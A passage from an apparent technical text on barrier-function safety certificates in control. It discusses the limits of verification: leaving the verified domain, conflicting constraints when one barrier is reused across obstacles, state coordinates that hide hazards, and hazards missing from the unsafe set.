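### Leaving the domain and missing hazards

The barrier proof no longer applies once the state leaves the domain on which the barrier function B was verified, as can happen with the cart-pole. Treating the edge of the domain as unsafe fixes this by requiring B to be positive there, but it can make the certified region smaller.

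Bhave and Khound's guarantee also ends when the state leaves the verified set. They train one barrier function in coordinates relative to a single obstacle and reuse it for every obstacle on a map. Their theorem assumes that one input can satisfy all the obstacles' conditions at once. If one obstacle requires an input u ≥ 0.5 and another requires u ≤ −0.5, each condition can be met alone, but no input meets both.

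A poor choice of state variables can also hide a hazard. In one study, a simulated planar aircraft approaching an obstacle from below could brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limited how fast it slowed down. Approaching from above, it could brake with its engine. Coordinates that omitted the direction to the obstacle gave both situations the same barrier value, and with these coordinates the aircraft flew into obstacles. The researchers provide a test that can reveal such missing information before training. However, they checked the barrier conditions only on samples, and their theorem does not cover the extra safeguards in the deployed controller.

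Verification can't find a hazard that nobody put into X_U. If a vehicle is parked at y = 2, the car's lane-keeping proof remains valid, but the car may hit the vehicle. Finding such hazards requires people who know the road. A run-time monitor can help with the other assumptions, for example by comparing the measured motion with the model's prediction and switching to a fallback controller when the difference exceeds ε.
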